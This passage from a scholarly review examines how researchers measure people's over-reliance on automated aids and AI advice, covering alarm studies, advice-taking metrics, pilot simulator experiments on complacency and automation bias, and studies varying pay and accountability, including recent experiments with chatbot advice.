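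All three teams found that false alarms affect how people respond to silence as well as to alerts. Only Rice found that misses affect compliance. This difference may not be real, because Dixon and colleagues had only seven or eight students in each group, too few to detect a small effect.

Whether false alarms or misses do more harm depends partly on how they are counted. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms harmed detection more than an equal number of misses did. But in a study by Gérard and Manzey that Wiczorek and colleagues cite, compliance fell by about 25% when the share of correct alerts dropped from 90% to 70%, while reliance fell by about as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. People may lose trust in the system's silence faster because they fear missing a danger more than acting on a false alarm.

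### Measures for AI advice

AI advisers usually give an answer every time, so researchers can't compare how people respond to alerts and to silence. Most instead use a procedure from research on human advice, in which participants give an answer, see the adviser's answer and can then change their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this procedure.

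Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, give clear definitions of three common measures. Agreement is the share of all cases in which the participant's answer matches the AI's. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which she changes her answer to match. The third, usually called weight of advice, applies to numerical estimates:

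Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a clerk first estimates a 20% chance of fraud, then sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, the clerk has moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.25.

None of these measures accounts for whether the AI was right. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed measuring how often a person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and how often she keeps her own answer when only she was right.

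Suppose a clerk decides 100 claims in this way. At first, she and the AI are both right on 50 claims and both wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 30, and only the clerk is right on 10. She switches to the AI's answer in 24 of the 30 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own in 3 of the 10 where only she is right. She never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| Measure | Cases | Result |
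|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91 of 100 | 0.91 |
| Switching after a disagreement | 31 of 40 | 0.78 |
| Rightly switching | 24 of 30 | 0.80 |
| Rightly holding firm | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Correct final decisions | 77 of 100 | 0.77 |

The clerk could hardly tell good advice from bad. She switched to the AI's answer in 80% of the cases where it was right and she was wrong, but also in 7 of the 10 cases where it was wrong and she was right. Her rates of correctly switching (0.80) and correctly keeping her own answer (0.30) add up to 1.10, compared with about 1 for someone who switched at random. The AI improved her accuracy from 60% to 77%, but she would have reached 80% by accepting all its answers.

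The clerk's over-reliance can be calculated in three ways. She ended up with the AI's answer in 17 of the 20 cases where it was wrong, which is 85%. She had started with the correct answer in 10 of those 20 cases and gave it up in 7, which is 70%. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix divides those 7 cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 17.5%. The 70% figure best fits the idea that an over-reliant person could have done better without the aid, because in the other 10 of the 17 cases the clerk had been wrong from the start. Comparing rates of over-reliance across studies therefore requires checking their denominators.

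The paired rates also show when a change to the AI merely makes people more or less willing to switch. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that used examples with explanations that listed the features the AI had used. People who saw examples switched more often when they should have, but held firm less often when they should have. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the opposite among 126 people who classified images. Explanations shown with the AI's confidence made people better at holding firm and worse at switching. In both studies, people may only have become more or less willing to switch, without getting better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

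A single score can hide how often people follow wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). When most advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will tend to raise the overall score. The clerk in the example could raise her accuracy to 80% by following all the advice she receives.

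The definitions in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) show that, on yes-or-no questions, the paired rates leave out every case in which the person's first answer matched the AI's. They therefore miss the harm an AI can do by agreeing with a person's mistake. For example, a clerk who wrongly suspects a claimant might have looked again if the software had not confirmed her suspicion. Raees and Papangelis found that only two of the 22 studies also classified the cases in which the AI agreed with the person.

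Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation may also make them more careful. Fogliato and colleagues chose this procedure partly because earlier research had found that it reduces over-reliance. A clerk who would normally accept the score without opening the file cannot do so in such a study, because she has to judge the claim first. So the standard way of measuring reliance on AI largely rules out one of the main ways in which people over-rely.

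The procedure suits chatbots even less well, because a person may talk to one for an hour without forming an answer of her own. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that someone may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation. They suggest comparing a user's draft with her final text to see how much she took from the chatbot, and tracking its influence from one turn to the next. When there is no correct answer, researchers cannot tell from these measures whether the influence was excessive.

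### Checking, looking and questionnaires

Researchers can also record whether people check a system's output. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend counting how often users click on a chatbot's sources and ask follow-up questions. These counts can reveal a risk that the paired rates miss. A clerk who accepts 100 correct scores without opening a file makes no mistakes, but nothing would have stopped her from accepting a wrong one. A low rate of checking is not a fault in itself, though, because checking is not always worth the effort.

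Eye tracking can record checking that involves no clicks. Dixon and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Wickens, Dixon and others tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights. When the alarm often sounded falsely, the pilots looked more at the gauges it monitored and less at their other tasks. This supports the idea that false alarms make people trust an alarm's silence less, though again the pilots may have been preparing for the next alarm. A glance also doesn't prove understanding, since a clerk may look at two dates of birth without noticing that they differ.

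Researchers use questionnaires to ask people directly about their attitudes. In 2000, Jian and colleagues asked people to describe trust and compare words connected with it, and used the answers to develop a widely used scale of 12 statements about trust and distrust. The Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, from 1993, covers attitudes to everyday automated devices. It measures a tendency that might lead to complacency, so researchers still have to observe how people monitor a machine to find out whether they are complacent.

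People's reports of their own reliance only weakly predict their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. That is respectable for psychology, but the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. Self-reported reliance had a lower correlation, 0.26, with how often people used the AI's explanations.

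Ratings and behaviour sometimes move in opposite directions. The students who searched for blurred digits also rated their confidence after each answer. Compliance measured by their cutoffs was higher in the second block with cues than in the first, but compliance measured by how much confidence the red cues gave them had disappeared by then.

Answers also depend on what people imagine the AI doing. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) asked 121 people which of three AI advisers, if any, they would use for various tasks. People rejected all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, but in 38% when it would act on their behalf. A general question about trusting "the AI" would miss that difference.

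Questionnaires may be more useful as evidence of belief. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray studied operators supervising a simulated industrial process. Their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. If that holds more widely, a person who follows a machine while rating it as untrustworthy probably has some reason other than belief in its competence. Raees and Papangelis note that people sometimes have to rely on systems they do not trust much.

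### What participants earn

Researchers studying trust usually pay participants for correct answers or pay them a fixed amount. Both kinds of payment can affect how much people seem to rely on an automated aid. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by online workers. Of these, 83 reported a basic payment and 52 a bonus, usually for accuracy. Only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results, and 8 did not mention payment.

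Studies often pay participants very little for accuracy. One study that Kaur and colleagues describe paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. Suppose a worker could raise her chance of being right from 70% to 85% by checking the AI's advice. Checking would earn her about one extra cent, which is worth about three seconds of her time at $12 an hour. If she skipped a check that took longer, a researcher might record her as over-relying on the AI when she was being sensible about her time.

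Participants in another study received $1 for taking part and a $5 bonus if their accuracy exceeded 65%. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, participants could very probably earn such a bonus by accepting all of its answers, so a bonus for accuracy does not necessarily encourage people to think for themselves.

Experiments that vary the payment have had mixed results. Kaur and colleagues cite one in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake did not affect trust, at least within a small range. The tasks and measures were too different for a direct comparison.

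Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of uneven rewards. Online workers read descriptions of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would be rearrested within three years. After answering, they saw an algorithm's prediction and could revise their answers. In the second half of the experiment, some earned 36 cents for correctly predicting a rearrest and 18 cents for correctly predicting no rearrest. Others earned the reverse, and a third group earned 27 cents for either correct prediction.

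Payment had no detectable effect on participants' initial predictions or on how much they followed the algorithm. All three groups initially predicted a rearrest in 57% to 59% of cases. Most participants had understood the rules, since 90% could state the rewards correctly afterwards. Telling participants the true outcomes during the first half did affect how often they later agreed with the algorithm. Among those it had mostly contradicted on the hard cases, the later agreement rate was 66% with this feedback and 76% without it.

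The result covers a selected group, because Fogliato and colleagues excluded 369 of the 862 people they recruited for failing the attention checks. It also provides little evidence about pressure at work, because an extra 18 cents doesn't put people under the same pressure as the fear of a bad annual review, and nobody gained or lost anything specifically for disagreeing with the algorithm. Fogliato and colleagues doubt that small bonuses can substitute for the consequences of real decisions.

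### Why belief and pressure can produce the same score

The usual study procedure would not distinguish the clerk who trusts the software over two dates of birth from the colleague who fears her annual review. Each would first judge the claim honest and then call it fraudulent after seeing the score, so both would count as having wrongly switched. Tracking their eyes or clicks would not distinguish them either, since both opened and read the file.

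Some definitions add to the confusion. Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as typically unintentional and arising from misplaced trust or expectations. The second clerk is not over-relying by that description, but the behavioural measures would still count her as over-reliant. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that people also follow AI to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk.

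A trust questionnaire might distinguish the two clerks if the second one answered frankly, but she may not if she thinks her manager will read her answers. Even a frank answer would not show why she follows the software, because someone who distrusts it and follows it anyway may be afraid, or may be tired and have 50 more files to get through.

A better method is to ask for a belief as well as a decision. Fogliato and colleagues had participants estimate the probability of a rearrest and then give a yes-or-no prediction. Only the yes-or-no prediction affected their pay, so uneven rewards could have changed it without changing the probability estimate. The rewards changed neither, but the same design could test for pressure. A clerk who privately puts the chance of fraud at 10% but still refuses the claim has not simply adopted the software's view.

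A clerk who follows the software against her private estimate may have her own reason, such as thinking it much worse to pay a fraudulent claim than to refuse an honest one. To rule that out, a researcher would have to randomly assign some clerks to face a penalty for overruling the software, and see whether their decisions changed while their private estimates stayed the same. The clerks would also have to believe that their manager would never see those estimates.

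## Simulator experiments on complacency and automation bias

In most simulator experiments, nobody rewards participants for agreeing with the machine or punishes them for overruling it. If they still miss its failures or act on its mistakes, pressure to comply is an unlikely reason. These experiments are good evidence that over-reliance can occur without pressure, but they cannot show how much of the over-reliance in real workplaces does.

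### Missing failures while busy with other tasks

Much of the later work on complacency builds on an experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice and respond to any malfunction the routine missed.

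For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, and it caught either about 88% or 56% of malfunctions. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine noticed only 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% among those whose routine varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, participants noticed nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied.

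So anyone who was looking could easily see the failures. The number of failures doesn't explain the gap either, since the varying routine's average reliability was about the same as the average of the two constant ones. A more likely explanation is that people turn to their other work once they have seen a machine perform steadily and formed a settled view of it, which they never quite do if its performance keeps changing.

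No airline would accept a system that missed one engine malfunction in eight. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once, early or late in the session. Among participants who had other tasks, more missed the failure when it came late. Such experiments need many participants, because each one provides only one result, a detection or a miss.

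Experiments with few failures also capture the first-failure effect, which experiments with many failures mostly miss. People often respond worse to an aid's first failure than to later ones, because they learn from the first failure to watch the aid. An experiment with dozens of failures averages one first failure with many later ones, so it probably understates how badly people respond when a system that has worked for years finally fails.

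Experts can also become complacent. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts, in which aircraft come too close together. The controllers did better with the aid when it was right. When it failed to flag a conflict, they were less likely to notice it than when they worked without an aid, and eye tracking suggested that they had been looking at the radar less. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review reports complacency in both novices and experts.

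Some related evidence comes from real air traffic. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain why aircraft over Sweden had come too close together in 2011 and 2012 even though the controllers' conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that examining the potential conflicts the tool presents leaves controllers less time to search for conflicts themselves. If so, a controller who is diligently checking the tool's output, and is not complacent, could still miss something.

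### What an aid adds and what it costs

Experiments that report only what happens when an aid fails can make the aid look worse than having none. Skitka's report to NASA gives enough detail to compare an aid's benefits with its drawbacks. In one of its five studies, 80 students steered with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. They had to respond to 100 events in a little more than an hour. Half the students had an aid that prompted them about 94 of the events. It gave no prompt for the other six, and six of its prompts were wrong. Skitka had told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and the map were always right.

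| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid responded correctly to about 11 more events than those without it when the aid was right, and to about six fewer when it failed. Even this comparison is slightly biased against the aid. The totals add up only if the unaided group received full marks for the six events with wrong prompts, although those students had no prompts to resist. Students also got credit for any response to the six unprompted events, even an incorrect one.

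Over all 100 events in the experiment, students with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did better than students without one. They did worse on the events where the aid failed. In the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) write that people in non-automated settings outperformed those with the aid, which can suggest that the aid lowered performance overall.

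Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much each event matters. If the 11 extra successes are minor adjustments and one of the six failures involves a fire, the aid is not worth using, despite the higher total.

On average, the students estimated that the aid notified them of about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were right. The true figure was 94% in both cases. They underestimated the aid but still obeyed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong directives, and almost a quarter of them obeyed all six. This fits poorly with the view that people follow bad advice because they overrate the machine. However, the students gave these estimates after the task and may have trusted the aid more while they were using it.

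### A checklist and a false fire alert

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in more realistic simulations. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had crews deal with an engine problem using either a paper checklist or an electronic one. With the most automated version, 75% of crews shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using paper. The electronic checklist displayed the state of the aircraft's systems, which encouraged crews to read the checklist instead of the instruments.

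Crews who carried out the steps from memory also tended to gather less information. Mosier and colleagues concluded that the danger came from making the procedure more automatic, whether by machine or by habit. On that reading, automation bias is partly a problem that existed before automation, since a pilot who has rehearsed a response many times may also stop checking the gauges.

A later study, *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), tested how pilots respond to a false alert. The participants flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During a simulated flight, the computer reported an engine fire while the engine's other indicators remained normal, and every pilot shut the engine down.

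When questioned afterwards, the pilots said that such a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire. Many also remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown, which Mosier and colleagues called "phantom memory". If these memories formed during the flight, the alert had changed what the pilots believed they were seeing, and training them to compare the alert with the instruments might do little good. But the pilots may have filled in the missing signs afterwards, when asked to explain why they had shut down a healthy engine, and an interview after the flight cannot show which happened.

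A pilot might also reasonably obey a fire alert that is probably false, as the models of warnings imply, because an airliner can usually fly safely on its remaining engine or engines, whereas an engine fire can destroy it. The pilots themselves, however, said that the alert alone was not enough. Still, professional pilots know that an investigator would question them about a fire alert they ignored, and they don't forget this in a simulator. They were therefore under more pressure than Skitka's students, who received course credit for taking part.

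### Right and wrong advice about ice

Ice can make an aircraft stall by building up on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. A pilot should usually push the nose down to recover from a wing stall and pull back to recover from a tailplane stall, so advice about the wrong kind of ice can cause an accident.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two decision aids for in-flight icing with 27 commercial pilots. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was, nine had a command display, which recommended a response, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches to landing, 16 of them with ice. The aids were right 70% of the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so the pilots had some evidence of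 their own.

In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. The harm from inaccurate information was therefore much larger than the benefit from accurate information. Over 100 encounters with ice, an aid that was right 70 times would lead to about 39 stalls, 27 of them when it was wrong, compared with 30 stalls without it. If pilots kept responding the same way, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time just to match the stall rate without it. At 95%, it would reduce stalls to about 22.

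It is unclear how well the pilots could have checked the aid, because they had little time and the physical signs of the two kinds of icing can be hard to tell apart. Wrong information was especially harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar, and pilots presumably had the least basis for questioning it in those cases.

When the aid was wrong, the command display did more harm than the status display. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless an aid is perfectly reliable. A pilot who sees "tailplane ice" still has to decide what to do, which leaves a moment to notice that something doesn't fit. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, think a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, even at the risk of a wrong action. That is hard to accept with an aid as unreliable as this one, but with a much better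 aid the seconds saved could easily be worth more than the chance to reflect.

### Practice, training and a second person

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The second conclusion is a little too strong if it means that training and instructions cannot even reduce the bias.

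In another of the NASA studies, Skitka had 48 students do the simulated flight task alone and another 96 do it in pairs. She told a third of the groups that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and a third that they must. She instructed the remaining third to check and also told them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

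Telling students that they must check made no reliable difference, and neither did the word on the screen. Explaining the errors did help. Students who had heard about them followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong directives, about a third fewer than the 3.8 followed by students who had heard only that they could check. But they still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives, and they may have guessed the experiment's purpose, since their training described the mistakes that Skitka was counting.

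None of these measures affected omission errors. A wrong directive appears at a particular moment, so a trained person knows when to check. A silent failure gives no such cue, so catching it requires constant attention to gauges that are nearly always normal.

Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, even though cockpits have two pilots partly because two people are expected to catch more. But the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. Both students were therefore watching an automated system while busy with something else, the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues had found complacency. A second person with nothing to do except watch the gauges might be more useful.

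Experience of failure seems to work better than a warning to be careful at reducing complacency. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis than those who had not, although they still did not check everything they needed to. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people monitored an automated task better after a short period of doing it by hand.

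Both remedies have drawbacks. Someone has to stage convincing failures without damaging anything, and people lose the benefit of the automation while they do a task by hand. These short experiments also don't show how long the effects last. The first-failure effect suggests that a failure makes people watchful, but months of faultless performance may well make them relax again.

### Whether looking away is a mistake

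The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not make someone complacent. In *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003), he argued that people have to divide their attention, so a sensible person looks only occasionally at a source that rarely provides new information. Even someone who divides her attention perfectly, whom Moray called "eutactic", will miss some failures because she is rightly looking elsewhere when they happen. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to show that people looked less often than they should have.

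Skitka's experiment shows why the objection has force. A gauge that entered the danger zone stayed there for ten seconds if nobody responded, so a student could catch every gauge event by looking at the gauges once every ten seconds, or 400 times over the whole task. Without the aid, the student would catch 78 events this way, about one for every five looks. With the aid, only four of those events came without a prompt, so the student would need about 100 extra looks to catch each one. It is not clear that this is worth the effort for a student who will get the same course credit either way.

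The same experiment also offers some evidence against him. If the students with the aid were wisely spending their attention elsewhere, they should have steered better than the students without it, but the difference was not significant. They also reported putting in just as much effort. They do not seem to have made good use of the attention they saved on the gauges.

Commission errors are even harder to excuse in this way. To catch the six wrong prompts, a student had to glance at the gauges or the map after each of the 94 prompts, or about 16 times for each mistake caught. The prompt showed her when to look and what to look at, and she was about to press a button anyway. Avoiding a mistake in an aircraft is worth that much effort, though avoiding one in a psychology laboratory may not be.

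Moray's argument does not fit the 1993 experiment particularly well either. The group that noticed only 33% of failures included people whose automated routine missed 44% of all malfunctions, so they were not monitoring a source that rarely has anything new to show. Moray could reply that how often people should look also depends on how much a missed malfunction matters compared with poor steering. Researchers cannot calculate that frequency without an agreed weight for each kind of mistake.

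He is surely right about what researchers should measure. Bahner and colleagues partly measured this by comparing the information people checked with the information they needed to verify each diagnosis. But some of the checks needed for verification may not be worth the time they take, so a person who skips them may still be eutactic.

### Complacency as a folk label

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that complacency is one of a family of everyday labels that researchers have mistaken for explanations. If an investigator decides that a crew missed a failure because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it, the label explains nothing. No finding could refute such an explanation either, because any crew that misses a failure will count as complacent.

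Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the related concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around you). They argued that a large body of experiments supports these concepts and that researchers can measure each one separately from performance, for instance through behaviour, physiological measurements or questionnaires.

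The reply works for complacency when researchers record where people look. The controllers who looked less at the radar could still have noticed the conflict, so a link between looking less and missing more is a real finding. The reply works less well for the 1993 experiment, in which Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from the failures that people missed. They put the word in quotation marks in their title, perhaps because they had similar doubts. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is strongest against accident reports, because investigators seldom know where a crew was looking and may find it convenient to blame a state of mind.

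### Older machines, short sessions and low stakes

The machines in these experiments are old. The 1993 study ran on an IBM personal computer, and Skitka's students used a 486 with a 14-inch monitor and NASA software from 1989. Their aids did little more than watch gauges and display short messages. The cockpit studies have dated less. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) includes a table of aircraft generations that places integrated alerting systems with the Boeing 757 and 767, and electronic checklists with later types such as the 777. Airlines still fly all of these aircraft. The icing aid, by contrast, imitated a system that engineers were still developing.

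None of these aids could explain its advice or answer a pilot's questions. An aid that can do both might make its mistakes easier to spot, or it might talk people out of their doubts, and experiments on messages such as "engine fire" cannot show which. In recent research on air traffic control, Li, Li and Lyu (2025) used eye tracking to study why controllers in digital towers fail to notice warnings (*Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*). This is a different problem from over-reliance, because a controller who overlooks a warning on a crowded screen has not relied too much on the system that issued it.

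Failure rates matter more than the age of the hardware. The aids in these experiments gave wrong advice or missed events between 6% and 44% of the time, far more often than a certified aircraft system would. Frequent failures probably keep people more alert than they would be at work. Frequent failures also make an aid's overall value look worse, since even a harmful response to wrong advice does little damage overall if the advice is almost never wrong. So the experiments may well understate how badly people handle a failure and overstate how often their poor handling matters.

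The sessions were also short. Skitka's students had used their aid for about an hour, while a pilot may use the same alerting system for years. In that time, the pilot can grow complacent but can also learn which alerts to doubt.

Nobody's job was at stake in these experiments, which for students removed the ordinary reasons for being careful and most of the pressure to comply. Unlike a pilot in flight, a student who misses a failure does not risk losing a licence or her life. Mosier and colleagues tried to restore some of those reasons by making certain pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, answering to a researcher is a mild consequence for someone who is normally responsible for an aircraft full of passengers.

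## Experiments that change rewards, penalties and accountability

In most simulator experiments, people have little to gain or lose by following the machine. Other researchers randomly choose which participants to pay for correct answers or ask to justify their decisions, then compare how closely each group follows the same machine. Because the groups are random, a large difference between them is good evidence that the payment or accountability caused it.

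### Having to answer for accuracy or for speed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, had 181 people who were not pilots do the simulated flight task that Skitka also used in the NASA studies. Some participants expected to have to justify either their overall performance or one aspect of it (accuracy, speed or steering). Those who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Expecting to justify speed or steering did not reduce these errors.

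A participant who had to justify her steering had a good reason to watch the moving target and leave the gauges to the aid, because the researchers had told her that steering mattered. Similarly, a clerk whose manager counts the claims she closes each day is accountable, but every file she opens lowers her count.

Accountability for accuracy also worked better than an instruction to be careful. In one of the NASA studies, telling students that they must check the aid's directives had made no reliable difference, but those students didn't have to answer to anyone if they failed to check.

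In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable did not help, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, though, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might not help. Mosier and colleagues could not rule this out, because they did not assign the feeling at random and compared pilots by how accountable they felt only after the main test found no effect.

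Accountability may matter more when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. If the accountable students had followed every recommendation, they would have been wrong twice as often with the worse aid, so they must have used some judgment of their own. With so few students across four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller difference.

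In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins points out that most research on accountability has looked at how people deal with each other, not with automation. When a machine is involved, which decisions a person has to justify matters a great deal. The researchers in these experiments held participants accountable but did not mind whether they agreed with the aid. A clerk who has to explain every override to her manager, but never an acceptance, is also accountable, but in a way that gives her a reason to follow the score even when it is wrong.

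### Wrong advice and the option of not answering

Someone who doubts a machine can put off deciding instead of overruling it, as when a clerk asks a claimant for another document. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model's answers were nearly always wrong.

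The first two experiments offered no money for correct answers. Participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other. With the AI, they declined only 6% and 3%.

This striking change in behaviour isn't yet evidence of a mistake, because wrong answers carried no penalty. A guess was at least as good as an "I don't know", and the AI provided guesses for free.

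In the other three experiments, Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question. Study 4 was the same except that the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
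|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The money made people rely less on the AI. In Study 2, they asked for its advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and in Study 3 on 4.53 instead of 5.27. They also gave more correct answers. In Study 4, people with the AI got its advice automatically, so the rise in correct answers from 7% to 14% must have come from people overruling it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked the answers up elsewhere. If that explained the improvement, the money should also have helped people who had no AI, but in Studies 3 and 4 it did not.

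Putting money at stake did much less to get people to say "I don't know" again. In Study 3, access to the AI lowered the rate at which people declined to answer by 30 percentage points without money at stake and by 33 points with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that people with the AI would respond less to the stakes than people without it, but none of the three experiments supported this.

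In Study 3, following the AI cost participants money if they had money at stake. The study's rates imply that these participants lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it. Anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

Study 2 suggests why they kept answering. On these terms, it pays to answer any question on which you are more than 50% sure. Among participants with money at stake, average confidence was 37.7 out of 100 without AI and 73.5 with it, though only 17% of the answers given with AI were correct. If the participants with AI were about 74% sure, answering was the right choice given what they believed. Paying for accuracy can do little about mistakes that people don't suspect they are making. Nobody gained anything by agreeing with the AI, so misplaced trust is a much better explanation than pressure. However,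 an average could hide doubts about particular questions, and people may not treat a 0–100 scale as a probability.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that, and anyone whose usual chatbot is good at film trivia could reasonably have expected the same from this one. When the researchers gave the same questions to stronger models, including GPT-5.5, the models were often right on all but the hardest. The participants' misplaced trust may therefore not have been careless. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree if the AI were usually right.

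### Payment with feedback on every answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

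In the first study, 359 people each tried seven problems. Those without the AI solved 45.8% of them. Those who could consult the AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure includes people who would have got the problem wrong anyway. More than half of the answers were wrong without the AI, and many of those were presumably the same tempting answers the AI gave. Some participants may have thought of 10 cents themselves and taken the AI's answer as confirmation. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% better measures the harm the AI did.

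The third study tested whether money and feedback would help. Of its 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each problem whether they had answered correctly. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback.

When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it in 80.0% of answers without payment and feedback, and in 57.7% with them. When it was right, the rate rose from 87.6% without payment and feedback to 92.2% with them. People therefore became better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. If they had only become more suspicious of the AI, they would have followed its correct answers less often too.

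These percentages exclude problems on which people did not consult the AI, and the payment might have changed which problems those were. But participants with payment and feedback also did better across all the problems for which the AI's answer was wrong, whether or not they consulted it, solving 45.5% of them instead of 30.7%.

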